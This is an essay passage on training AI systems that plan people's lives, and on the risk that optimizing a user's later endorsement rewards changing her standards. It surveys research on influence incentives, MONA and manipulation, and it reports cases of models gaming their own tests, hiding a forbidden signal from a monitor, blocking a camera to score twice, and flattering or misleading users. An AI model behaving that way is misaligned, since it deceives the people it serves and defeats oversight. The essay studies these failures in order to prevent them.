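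Something similar could easily happen with endorsement. If a project suits Lena perfectly, she gives it a 7 whatever the system does, so shaping can't raise her rating. There is much more room to raise it when the project suits her badly. People may resist shaping more when a project is wrong for them, but if they don't, the largest errors will tend to occur with the worst projects.

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this worry by imagining an evil AI that designs possible futures for people to inspect. It offers them a "siren world", which seems irresistible but hides something terrible. The longer an inspector studied it, the better they would feel they understood their own values. Armstrong then argued that the danger doesn't require an evil AI. If such worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one people would most approve of could find one that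 nobody designed. He also described "marketing worlds", which hide nothing terrible but are geared entirely toward winning the inspector's approval. A world that is good to live in will seldom rank first in such a search, because some of the resources that make it good could have been used to make it more appealing to the inspector.

Armstrong's thought experiment involves a search far larger than any company will run for Lena, and he thought the danger would be small in a search through only a few options. He also granted that good worlds might be more common than siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra work. But his point about closer inspection still applies to life-design systems. Developers might add a long interview, a week for Lena to think and a conversation with a friend before she answers. If they train the system on her final answer, they will also train it to get its proposals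 past these checks.

### When the person's standards can change

Carroll and colleagues give the argument its most precise form. Researchers usually describe a trained system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and a fixed reward function scores the transition. Carroll and colleagues instead let the score depend on a person's condition θ, which includes everything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give while in that condition. The system's action can change θ as well as s.

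The same event can then get different scores from different versions of the same person, and the developer has to decide which version's score counts. Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

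Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of which judge by the person's initial standards or by a version of the person chosen as authoritative, and some of which try to limit influence. Two of them matter most here. Write t for the time step and H for the number of steps the system takes into account, called the horizon. *Real-time reward* scores each step by the standards the person has at that step:

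R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

This resembles adding up immediate approval week by week. *Final reward* scores every step by the standards the person has at the end:

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Their second example, Bob, shows the difference. In each round, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob scores being left alone at −100 and being shown them at 100. Bob starts with his original outlook, which gives the following totals.

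| Rounds | Real-time reward, leave Bob alone | Real-time reward, always show theories | Final reward, leave Bob alone | Final reward, always show theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the system initially loses 100 points by converting Bob. Over three or more rounds, later rewards make up for this loss, so the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted.

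Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this pattern to a wider class of cases. The person has two possible sets of standards, the system can move them from the old set to the new one by a particular action, and they can never go back. Nothing happens by chance. Suppose that

(average score per step after the change) − (best average score per step without it) > ε,

for some positive number ε. Then, for a long enough horizon, every best-scoring policy under real-time reward changes the person's standards, so the objective has an influence incentive. The reasoning is simple. Bringing about the change has a fixed cost, while the advantage afterwards keeps adding up.

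Suppose Lena would rate her life a 5 every week if the system left her standards alone. If the system changes them, she rates it a 2 during ten weeks of friction and a 5.5 every week after that. The friction loses 30 points, which take 60 weeks to recover at half a point a week. A system that optimizes her ratings over twelve weeks therefore has no incentive to change her standards. Over 260 weeks, changing them loses 30 points and then gains 125. A shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safety, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, bring immediate gains.

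Someone could accept the result about Bob on the grounds that the converted Bob may be better off if he really gets that much out of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale and can meaningfully be added. If the original Bob made his objection larger to offset a longer horizon, the converted Bob could make his enthusiasm larger in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

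Another of the paper's examples shows how a system can gain by making a person score more generously. The original person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions would prefer the system to leave them alone, but over two rounds, leaving the person alone yields 10 points, while influencing them once and then leaving them alone yields 25. A life-design system might similarly raise its scores by teaching Lena to be grateful for everything. That could even be good for her, but the developers would learn very little from her scores about whether the cello was a good goal for her.

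### Why a later verdict gives the system a freer hand

The year-five question to Lena is much closer to final reward than to real-time reward, because she judges the whole five years by the standards she has at the end. Carroll and colleagues rate final reward the most susceptible to influence of their eight objectives and call it a "carte blanche."

The table shows why. Under real-time reward, the original Bob's objection lowers the system's reward once. Under final reward, it has no effect, because the converted Bob rescores the first round as well, so converting him increases the reward from the first round onward. Similarly, Lena could spend two miserable years telling the system that she wants to stop, but if she changes her mind by year five, her complaints won't reduce its reward.

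In effect, the system chooses both a life for Lena and the standards by which she will judge it. The more ways her standards could develop, the more endorsement the system can gain by choosing among them.

The theorem covers only real-time reward, so the case against final reward rests on this reasoning and on examples. In one example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. The best policy under final reward is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then let him stop. He regains his old ambition in time for the final evaluation and approves of all the years he spent hating his work. Here the system can secure his approval without giving him new standards, by controlling which of his existing ones he holds when he is asked.

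Asking Lena late, in year five, allows the final reward to reflect what she has learned about the cello by then. But the system gets the same credit for anything else that has made her more favorable.

### Welcome influence

In their formal argument, Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every version of the person, what each would say and how the system's actions lead from one version to another. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They also assume a definite baseline, which is fairly clear for one recommendation but much less clear for Lena, who without the system might have asked a friend, joined a choir or spent five years watching television.

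An influence incentive is also a property of the best-scoring policies, which training may never find. Maier and colleagues stress that training never fully achieves its objective, because the data are finite, the model has limits and the search stops early. They see this as another source of error, not as protection. For a life-design system, it could be either. The system may be unable to learn five-year patterns of influence from a few thousand delayed answers, but it can easily learn to write cheerful summaries and time its questions well.

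The best reply to the whole argument is that people often want a system to influence them. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which people may use mainly to change themselves. Their definition of an influence incentive counts every departure from the baseline, including side effects and improvements. If Lena learns to read music and starts to care about phrasing, the system has influenced her standards, and most people would consider that a success.

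Leaving Lena's standards alone is not neutral either. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health agencies deliberately shape preferences, for instance to discourage smoking, and they cite scholarship on how inequality shapes what people want. Suppose Lena never considered an instrument because a teacher told her at nine that she was unmusical. A system that preserved her standards would also preserve the effect of that remark.

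Carroll and colleagues consider this reply through an example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired she hates being nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time too. The scores are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 before the change, −100 and 100 after it. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone, though some would call nudging Diana paternalistic.

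Bob and Diana are the same case when described only by the possible conditions, actions and scores, so no formula that uses only those can treat them differently. A fuller description might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information from real people. Their framework also has no direct way to record what someone thinks about changing from one set of standards to another. This is a large omission in Lena's case, because her endorsement includes whether she wants to be someone who plays the cello.

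The example weakens the critics' argument in one respect, because they cannot show that a system manipulates people just by showing that its objective rewards influence. A good music teacher's objective would reward influence too. The example also creates a problem for supporters of the target. They need the training process to favor the teacher over the manipulator, but both can turn a reluctant Lena into an enthusiastic one and receive the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out whether the system told her the truth, whether she could have said no along the way, and whether she had asked for this kind of help.

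## The case for limiting the system's influence on its judge

A developer can accept the critics' whole argument and still want Lena to stand by her project after five years. On this view, the developer should stop rewarding the system for changes in Lena. If the system is not rewarded for changing her standards, it should focus on finding her a better project. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for recommender systems. Most of these methods need an estimate of what the person would have been like without the system, and that estimate causes many of their problems.

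### Scoring by the standards she would have had anyway

The simplest version freezes Lena's standards on the day she signs up and scores all five years by them. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock people into their starting point. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns its goals from Charlie's initial preferences, when he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it on his later preferences may not help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing.

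People's standards also change without any AI, so Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that moves with them, which they call *natural shifts reward*. It scores the step at time t as

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no system) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

This takes every set of standards θ that the person might have held at that time without the system, scores the step by each set, and weights each score by the probability that the person would have held that set. A Lena who never used the system would then judge the real Lena's fifth year. The system gains nothing by sending cheerful summaries that make the real Lena remember things more fondly, because the Lena who judges never read them.

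*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reaches a similar idea through causal diagrams. A message from the system can raise Lena's score along two paths, by improving her playing and by changing how she judges it. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through a chosen part of the world, called the "delicate state" because it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. During training, developers replace the actual delicate state with an estimate of what it would have been if the system had taken some default action.

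They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can push into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes. If the person's position counts as delicate, every plan gets the score it would have with the person still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a life-design system could adapt its coaching if a friend's concert made Lena fall in love with music, but it would earn nothing for causing that change.

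Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. They tried three ways of estimating what users' preferences would be without the system's influence: simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how preferences usually drift, and freezing them at their starting values. All three slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, but they also drifted when a recommender picked articles at random.

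So a system with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method gives safety only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unmotivated influence rarely does harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not from any amount of fumbling. Lena's tastes are probably not stable in this sense, because five years of weekly conversation about music would change them whether or not the training rewarded the change.

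The estimate is also hard to make. Nobody can interview the Lena who never used the system, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that beyond a single step, no experiment can measure these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Developers could put some applicants on a waiting list and track how their standards develop, but this would only give averages for people like Lena, and those people would be judging the cello without ever having played one.

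Even a perfect estimate can lead to bad results. Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. Without the system, he would never take up poetry, so he would keep his ambition. Natural shifts reward scores his life by that ambition. The best policy under this reward is therefore to get him writing and keep him at it, although he would rate each step of that life at −10 while living it. Similarly, if Lena would have kept a romantic idea of the cello without the system, her actual misery in her second winter would not count against the project at all.

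### Penalizing or capping the change

Developers can instead measure how much a system shifts people's preferences and penalize it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They set up the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained over a long horizon learned to push users toward those preferences.

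The penalized version added two scores to ordinary engagement and weighted all three equally. The first score measured how engaging users would have found the same items with their initial preferences. The second measured how engaging they would have found them with the preferences they would have developed from seeing randomly chosen items, which stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences without a recommender |
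|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but only from users whose preferences it had changed. Its choices had almost no value by those users' original preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement by roughly 30% and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the researchers trained the penalized system on that same sum, the increase is stronger evidence that the training worked than that the users were better off.

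Real developers cannot look up people's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' past choices. They used this model to train new recommenders and to estimate the scores. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but its estimate was much less accurate for the unpenalized recommender, which is the one a developer would most need to catch. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for that recommender when the true figure was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalized one when the true figure was 15.52.

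In the same way, a life-design system could score Lena's project by adding up three of her verdicts: the one she gives in year five, the one she would have given on the first day, and the one she would have given in year five without the system. A project she would endorse only after being changed would score lower than one she would have endorsed from the start. But this method would also penalize some good changes. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They combine several scores because they don't fully trust any of them.

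Kanwal and Tran cap the change instead. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the average preferences a person would have under the system and the average under a chosen baseline. Their bounded-influence constraint sets a total budget B and a limit δ_max for each step:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

Suppose that a number from 0 to 10 measures how much music matters to Lena, and that it would stay at 2 without the system. The developers set B at 12 and δ_max at 3, and consider four invented plans.

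| Plan | Gap from baseline in years 1 to 5 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lessons | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Allowed |
| Intensive first year | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | Over budget |
| Ever deeper immersion | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | Over budget and over the limit |
| Persuasion just before the survey | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | Allowed |

The last plan leaves Lena just as enthusiastic in year five as the steady lessons do, but it uses only a quarter as much of the budget, because a change counts against the budget every year it lasts. A system scored on her approval only at the survey date would do best to wait until shortly before then to influence her. Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control how fast preferences change, but their formula caps only the distance from the baseline, so a jump from 0 to 3 in one year passes. Developers could fix this by also limiting how much the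 gap may grow each year. A yearly limit of 1 would rule out the late persuasion but still allow the steady lessons.

The budget restricts lasting changes more severely. If the system taught Lena something in the first year that permanently shifted her preference by 1 point, that lesson alone would use up a budget of 12 in twelve years. The formula also compares averages, so a system with an even chance of making Lena obsessed with music or sick of it could leave her average preference at the baseline and use none of its budget.

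Besides the cap, Kanwal and Tran require what they call epistemic integrity, which means the system must not increase, on average, the factual errors behind a person's preferences. That would rule out the edited monthly summaries even if they fitted within the influence budget. Another constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between layers of preference, such as Lena's practice goal and her commitment to her sister. Developers would have to watch how the system meets this constraint, since the easiest way to end that conflict may be to persuade her that her sister matters less. When the system is unsure what Lena wants, it should also favor actions that keep her options open, so it might suggest renting a cello for a year before buying one.

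### Shortening the horizon

A system that looks only a short way ahead has less reason to change people, and developers can train it without estimating a baseline. In their work on changing rewards, Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for influence to make up for any reward lost in exerting it, but also keeps the system from accounting for later damage. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but loses trust over time. A short horizon would also make a life-design system overlook goals that take a long time to become rewarding. If it looked only one month ahead, it would never propose learning an instrument that starts with a year of scales.

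Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get long-term planning back without the long-term incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the system chooses the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action will help later on. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The system can learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look good to the overseer.

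In Lena's case, a panel of music teachers and counselors might rate the cello proposal before she has touched a cello, and rate each monthly summary before the system sends it. Her answer in year five would not be used in training, so leaving out the bad weeks would help the system only if the panel liked the shortened summary for its own sake.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) in three settings. In the one closest to Lena's case, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them, so it helped set the standard for its own work. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad code then passed. The MONA version earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

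In another setting, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to encode nationality in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's, even when they were identical. A monitor did not detect the encoding. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

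In the third setting, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. Heath (2026) confirmed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original data, that an ordinarily trained neural network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA version never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best system trained this way never did so either, but it completed the intended task only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, which may explain much of the difference.

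MONA does not stop a system from winning approval with a single misleading action. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot fix sycophancy and that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. If Lena were her own overseer, a flattering first proposal could work as well as it would without MONA. A panel would be harder to flatter but would know her less well.

The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide each loan, the hidden nationality signal returned. Developers of a life-design system would likewise lose the protection if they saved money by replacing the panel with a reward model trained on users' answers in year five, because that model would already favor the cheerful summaries. The panel has to learn from something, but the more closely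 its ratings follow what users eventually say, the more the training resembles the loop that MONA replaces.

Limiting the system's influence also means missing some good plans, because the system won't learn a plan that its overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems pose too little danger to justify this loss, and advise developers to improve their monitoring first.

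### Acting only when every version of her would agree

The most cautious proposal lets the system influence Lena, but only if every person she might become would be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

expected score by θ with the policy ≥ expected score by θ without the system

for every set of standards θ that the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, they would choose one that no other passing policy matches by every set of standards and beats by at least one.

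Here is how that might work for Lena, with invented scores out of 10:

| | Lena now | Lena as a musician | Lena as a boatbuilder | Lena content with quiet evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Cello | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Boatbuilding | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

If only the first three sets of standards were within Lena's reach, both projects would pass and the system could propose either. If she could also become someone content with quiet evenings, both would fail. A more persuasive system would make this worse, since it could lead her to more sets of standards, any of which could rule out a project.

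Inaction always passes the rule, because the rule compares each policy with inaction. It is the only policy that passes in the cases of Bob and Diana, so the rule forbids the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise, just as it forbids the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice.

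The rule defines doing nothing as harmless, but Lena might look back on five years of watching television and disagree. Askell and colleagues, writing about Claude, say that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's perspective. A company that took the same view of its life-design system could not accept a rule that usually prevents the system from suggesting anything.

### Changes that are the point of the project

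All these methods suit a recommender better than a life-design system. A news feed can be useful to someone whose tastes never change, but much of the good that playing the cello could do Lena depends on changing her. If developers block every effect that works by changing her standards, they block most of the benefit as well as the manipulation. Even the proposal influences her, since she had never thought of playing the cello before the system mentioned it.

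Good teachers often change their pupils' standards. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary, and they suggest that the right comparison in education may be a human tutor. If the system made Lena about as devoted to music as a good cello teacher would have, it would use almost none of its influence budget. This seems a sensible way to judge the system's coaching, but it is less useful for judging its proposal, because a cello teacher and a boatbuilder provide different baselines, and choosing a baseline already means choosing her project.

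A baseline without the system gets harder to define as more people use such systems. Suppose Lena's sister, her neighbors and most of her friends have one. If Lena goes without, she will still hear about their projects, join choirs their systems recommended and read magazines written for the systems' users. People on a waiting list would no longer show how standards develop without AI. Developers might then compare each new version with the previous one, but small shifts would add up, because each release would get a new budget for changing people's standards, measured from where the previous release had left them.

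The baseline can also contain harm. Lena's includes the teacher who told her at nine that she was unmusical. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough in cases of discrimination, addiction and violence, where a system may have to intervene to preserve a person's agency. That is hard to dispute, but someone must then decide which of Lena's existing standards result from harm and which are simply hers, a judgment the developers wanted to leave to Lena.

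### Telling teaching from manipulation

If some influence is welcome, developers need to know which kinds to allow, and limiting the total amount is the wrong approach. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. Designers can therefore err by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. A tight limit on influence helps prevent illegitimate changes, but it makes designers more likely to block legitimate ones as well.

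Ammann proposes judging the change by how far people determine it themselves. Under this criterion, the system could teach Lena to listen to chamber music if she asked it to, understood what it was doing and could stop whenever she liked, but it couldn't wait for a week when she was lonely to make its proposal. The criterion is less clear when people make choices on behalf of their later selves. Alice chose both to ban unhealthy food and, later, to lift the ban, and self-determination alone doesn't settle which choice her assistant should respect.

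Definitions of manipulation offer another way to draw the same distinction. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organizes them around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The monthly summaries that leave out Lena's bad weeks are a useful test case for these features.

Training gives the system an incentive to write such summaries if they raise its score, but it gives the same incentive to teach her well. Carroll and colleagues add that manipulation doesn't require an incentive, since a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text.

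Under one definition, a system intends an effect if it acts through some reasoning or planning about how the effect serves an objective. Developers could test for this by changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts. They could stop the summaries and check whether the same rosy account appears in the weekly conversations. The result would be evidence about the system's intent, but Lena is misled either way, even if training made such summaries more common without any planning by the system.

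An action usually counts as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, so judging harm still requires a baseline. Some influence that people barely notice may also do good, as when a government changes the default on organ donor forms.

Covertness, which Carroll and colleagues define as how unaware the person is of what the system is trying to change, roughly separates acceptable from unacceptable influence here. Lena knows that a music teacher is trying to change how she listens, but she doesn't know that her summaries leave out the winter. Covertness is still hard to measure, because people misunderstand how these systems work, and asking them whether a system influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes. The developers may not know what the system is doing either.

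Askell and colleagues give Claude a practical version of this idea, treating influence that it would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. A life-design system could easily tell Lena why it recommends practising scales. It would have more trouble telling her that it leaves out the bad weeks because people who are reminded of them give lower ratings. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to work out who Lena would have been without the system. But a system can disclose only the influence it can recognize, and it may be unable to give a reason for a habit that training selected. Disclosure also doesn't cancel the effect of the influence. Lena might know that the system talks to her about music every week and still judge the five years as a musician would.

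## The case for judging by something other than endorsement

The methods for limiting influence still score Lena's project by somebody's approval, whether hers on the first day, a panel's, or that of a Lena who never used the system. A developer might instead try to find out directly whether the project did her any good. People who favor this approach disagree about how to judge that. Some would measure her well-being, others would start from what she values or how a good assistant ought to behave, and others would ask what she is able to do after the five years. Her endorsement could still serve as a test.

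### Measured well-being

A developer who judged the system by users' well-being could send Lena a standard questionnaire every three months. The World Health Organization's five-item index, for example, asks how often in the past two weeks she has felt cheerful, calm or rested, and converts her answers to a score from 0 to 100. The questions don't mention the cello or the system, so she has no reason to skew her answers to defend the project or please the system. Her score would also change with her health and her sister's troubles, so the developer would have to compare many users with similar people randomly assigned not to use the system.

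*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, in which people's well-being did not track their readiness to take advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 people in the UK, let each choose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, with each group given a different combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the model had access to the person's background and survey answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies or interests. A filter caught potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them.

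About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Seeing personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People hardly seemed to adjust for the stakes, since more than 60% followed even the advice that an AI grader rated high-stakes.

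The researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. At follow-up the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this difference was at least as large in the hobby group. Motivated people may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better.

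If a developer had scored the model by how many people took its advice, the personal conversations would have scored 16 points higher, with no corresponding gain in well-being. That score might also have rewarded flattery, which was associated with more advice-following in an exploratory analysis.

The trial is weaker evidence against endorsement. Nobody asked participants whether they stood by the advice after thinking it over, and a change of career can take far longer than three weeks to pay off. The closest question was "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", and the answers, like the well-being scores, showed no difference between the two kinds of conversation. So participants' rough judgment in hindsight agreed with the well-being scores and uptake did not, although nobody had trained the model to improve that judgment. Both kinds of conversation were with a chatbot, so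 the comparison can't show that the advice was worthless. If anything, the hobby group is the closer match for Lena, who wants something to do with her time.

Two other trials measured satisfaction as well as outcomes. Schimpf and colleagues asked people how likely they were to recommend the goal-setting tool they had used. The AI coach scored about half a standard deviation higher than the written questionnaire, although people made almost the same progress with both. Across the whole sample, more satisfied people tended to report more progress two weeks later (a correlation of 0.30). Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to which tool had helped more, even though it was a reasonable guide to who would progress. The coach also made no difference to how far people pursued their goals for their own reasons, which is closer to endorsement than satisfaction is.

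In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. After the four weeks, there was no discernible difference in emotional or social health, but people who had used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

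Outcome measures can also reveal benefits that a developer would otherwise miss. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave half of 1,964 psychologically distressed women in Mexico free access to an AI mental health app. Over six months, their mental health improved by 0.29 standard deviations relative to the other half, an effect in the range of psychotherapy. The share of these women using the app fell from 82% in the first week to under 10% at six months, so a developer judging it by engagement would have thought it was failing. Extending access from three months to six raised use by 39% but added no further benefit.

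These women had a lot of room to improve. But Lena is healthy and fairly content, so her score on a scale designed to detect distress might barely change even if the cello became the best thing in her life. Her score might get worse during her second winter of practice, and a system judged by that score could then be rewarded for steering her toward something easier.

Well-being scores also come from Lena's own answers, which a system can influence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions lifted people's mood right after each conversation but had no lasting effect on their health. A life-design system could cheer Lena up during the two weeks that a questionnaire covers. It could also raise her score by taking the place of other people. If a questionnaire asked whether she had someone to confide in, she could answer yes because she confided in the system. *AI emotional support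 is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) followed 981 people who talked with an AI daily for 28 days, and found that their preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans when the conversations turned personal.

### What she values, and how a good assistant behaves

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so preferences are useful information about what matters to someone but a poor target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical score for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh quality against cost, but doubt that such a score can guide an assistant across a whole life.

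*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording values in a structured form, which it calls "thick models of value". A bare preference looks the same whether it comes from conviction, social pressure or addiction. One format the paper describes treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and leaves out anything that matters only as a means. An interviewer might learn that Lena likes chamber music for the way players adjust to one another without speaking. The interviewer might leave out her wish to look accomplished if she wants that only to meet people. The developer would then check how much of this wordless cooperation her five years contained. She might find it in planking a hull with someone as well as in playing in a quartet.

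This approach also helps the developer assess changes in Lena's standards. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or if it explains how two conflicting values fit together. Suppose Lena stops caring about playing fast because she realizes speed was mostly a way to impress people. She can point to the mistake she corrected, but she may have no such reason to give if she has merely drifted toward whatever the system praises.

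But a persuasive system can supply reasons too, and someone has to decide whether they are good by Lena's own standards. Edelman and colleagues describe legitimate changes of value as ones people "would endorse upon reflection", so endorsement still underlies their approach. They call the approach mostly theoretical so far and list distinguishing real moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

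Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest judging the assistant's conduct by the standards appropriate to its role. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, and it lets that person's values grow without manipulating them. It also takes other people's interests into account. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best.

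In Lena's case, reviewers would grade the system's messages. They might check whether it had admitted to guessing about her tastes, described the boatbuilding course fairly and noticed what the practice schedule did to her evenings with her sister. Researchers can automate some of this. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes one in which a simulated student wants guidance but wants to work out the answer alone. The assistant scores well if it gives real help without supplying the answer.

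Like the disclosure test, grading conduct requires no baseline, and it doesn't require Lena's verdict. But training on the grades would reward the system for winning over the reviewers, as it would with MONA's panel. The standard also gives little guidance on which project to propose. An assistant that stays agnostic about hard choices has no grounds for suggesting the cello over the boat, and Lena went to the system for a suggestion.

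### What she can do afterwards

The simplest capacity measure is a skill test. Music teachers could score recordings of Lena from the first and fifth years without knowing which was which. Researchers already evaluate some AI coaches by their users' performance. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that personalized feedback from an AI coach improved people's performance on all six dimensions the researchers had named in advance, and improved it more than video instruction did on four of them. A skill test would show that Lena had learned the cello, but not whether the cello was worth five years to her.

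A more general version measures how much a person can bring about. *AvE* (2020) proposes that an assistant can help someone without inferring their goal, by increasing their ability to affect their surroundings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines this ability, called empowerment, as the mutual information between a person's present action a and a future state s⁺, written I(a; s⁺). It is high when different actions reliably lead to different futures, and zero when the person's action has no effect on what happens.

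Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, tie the idea to goals. Let C_g be a person's chance of attaining goal g, marked down for delay. With the setting they favor, the person's power is

log₂ Σ_g C_g²,

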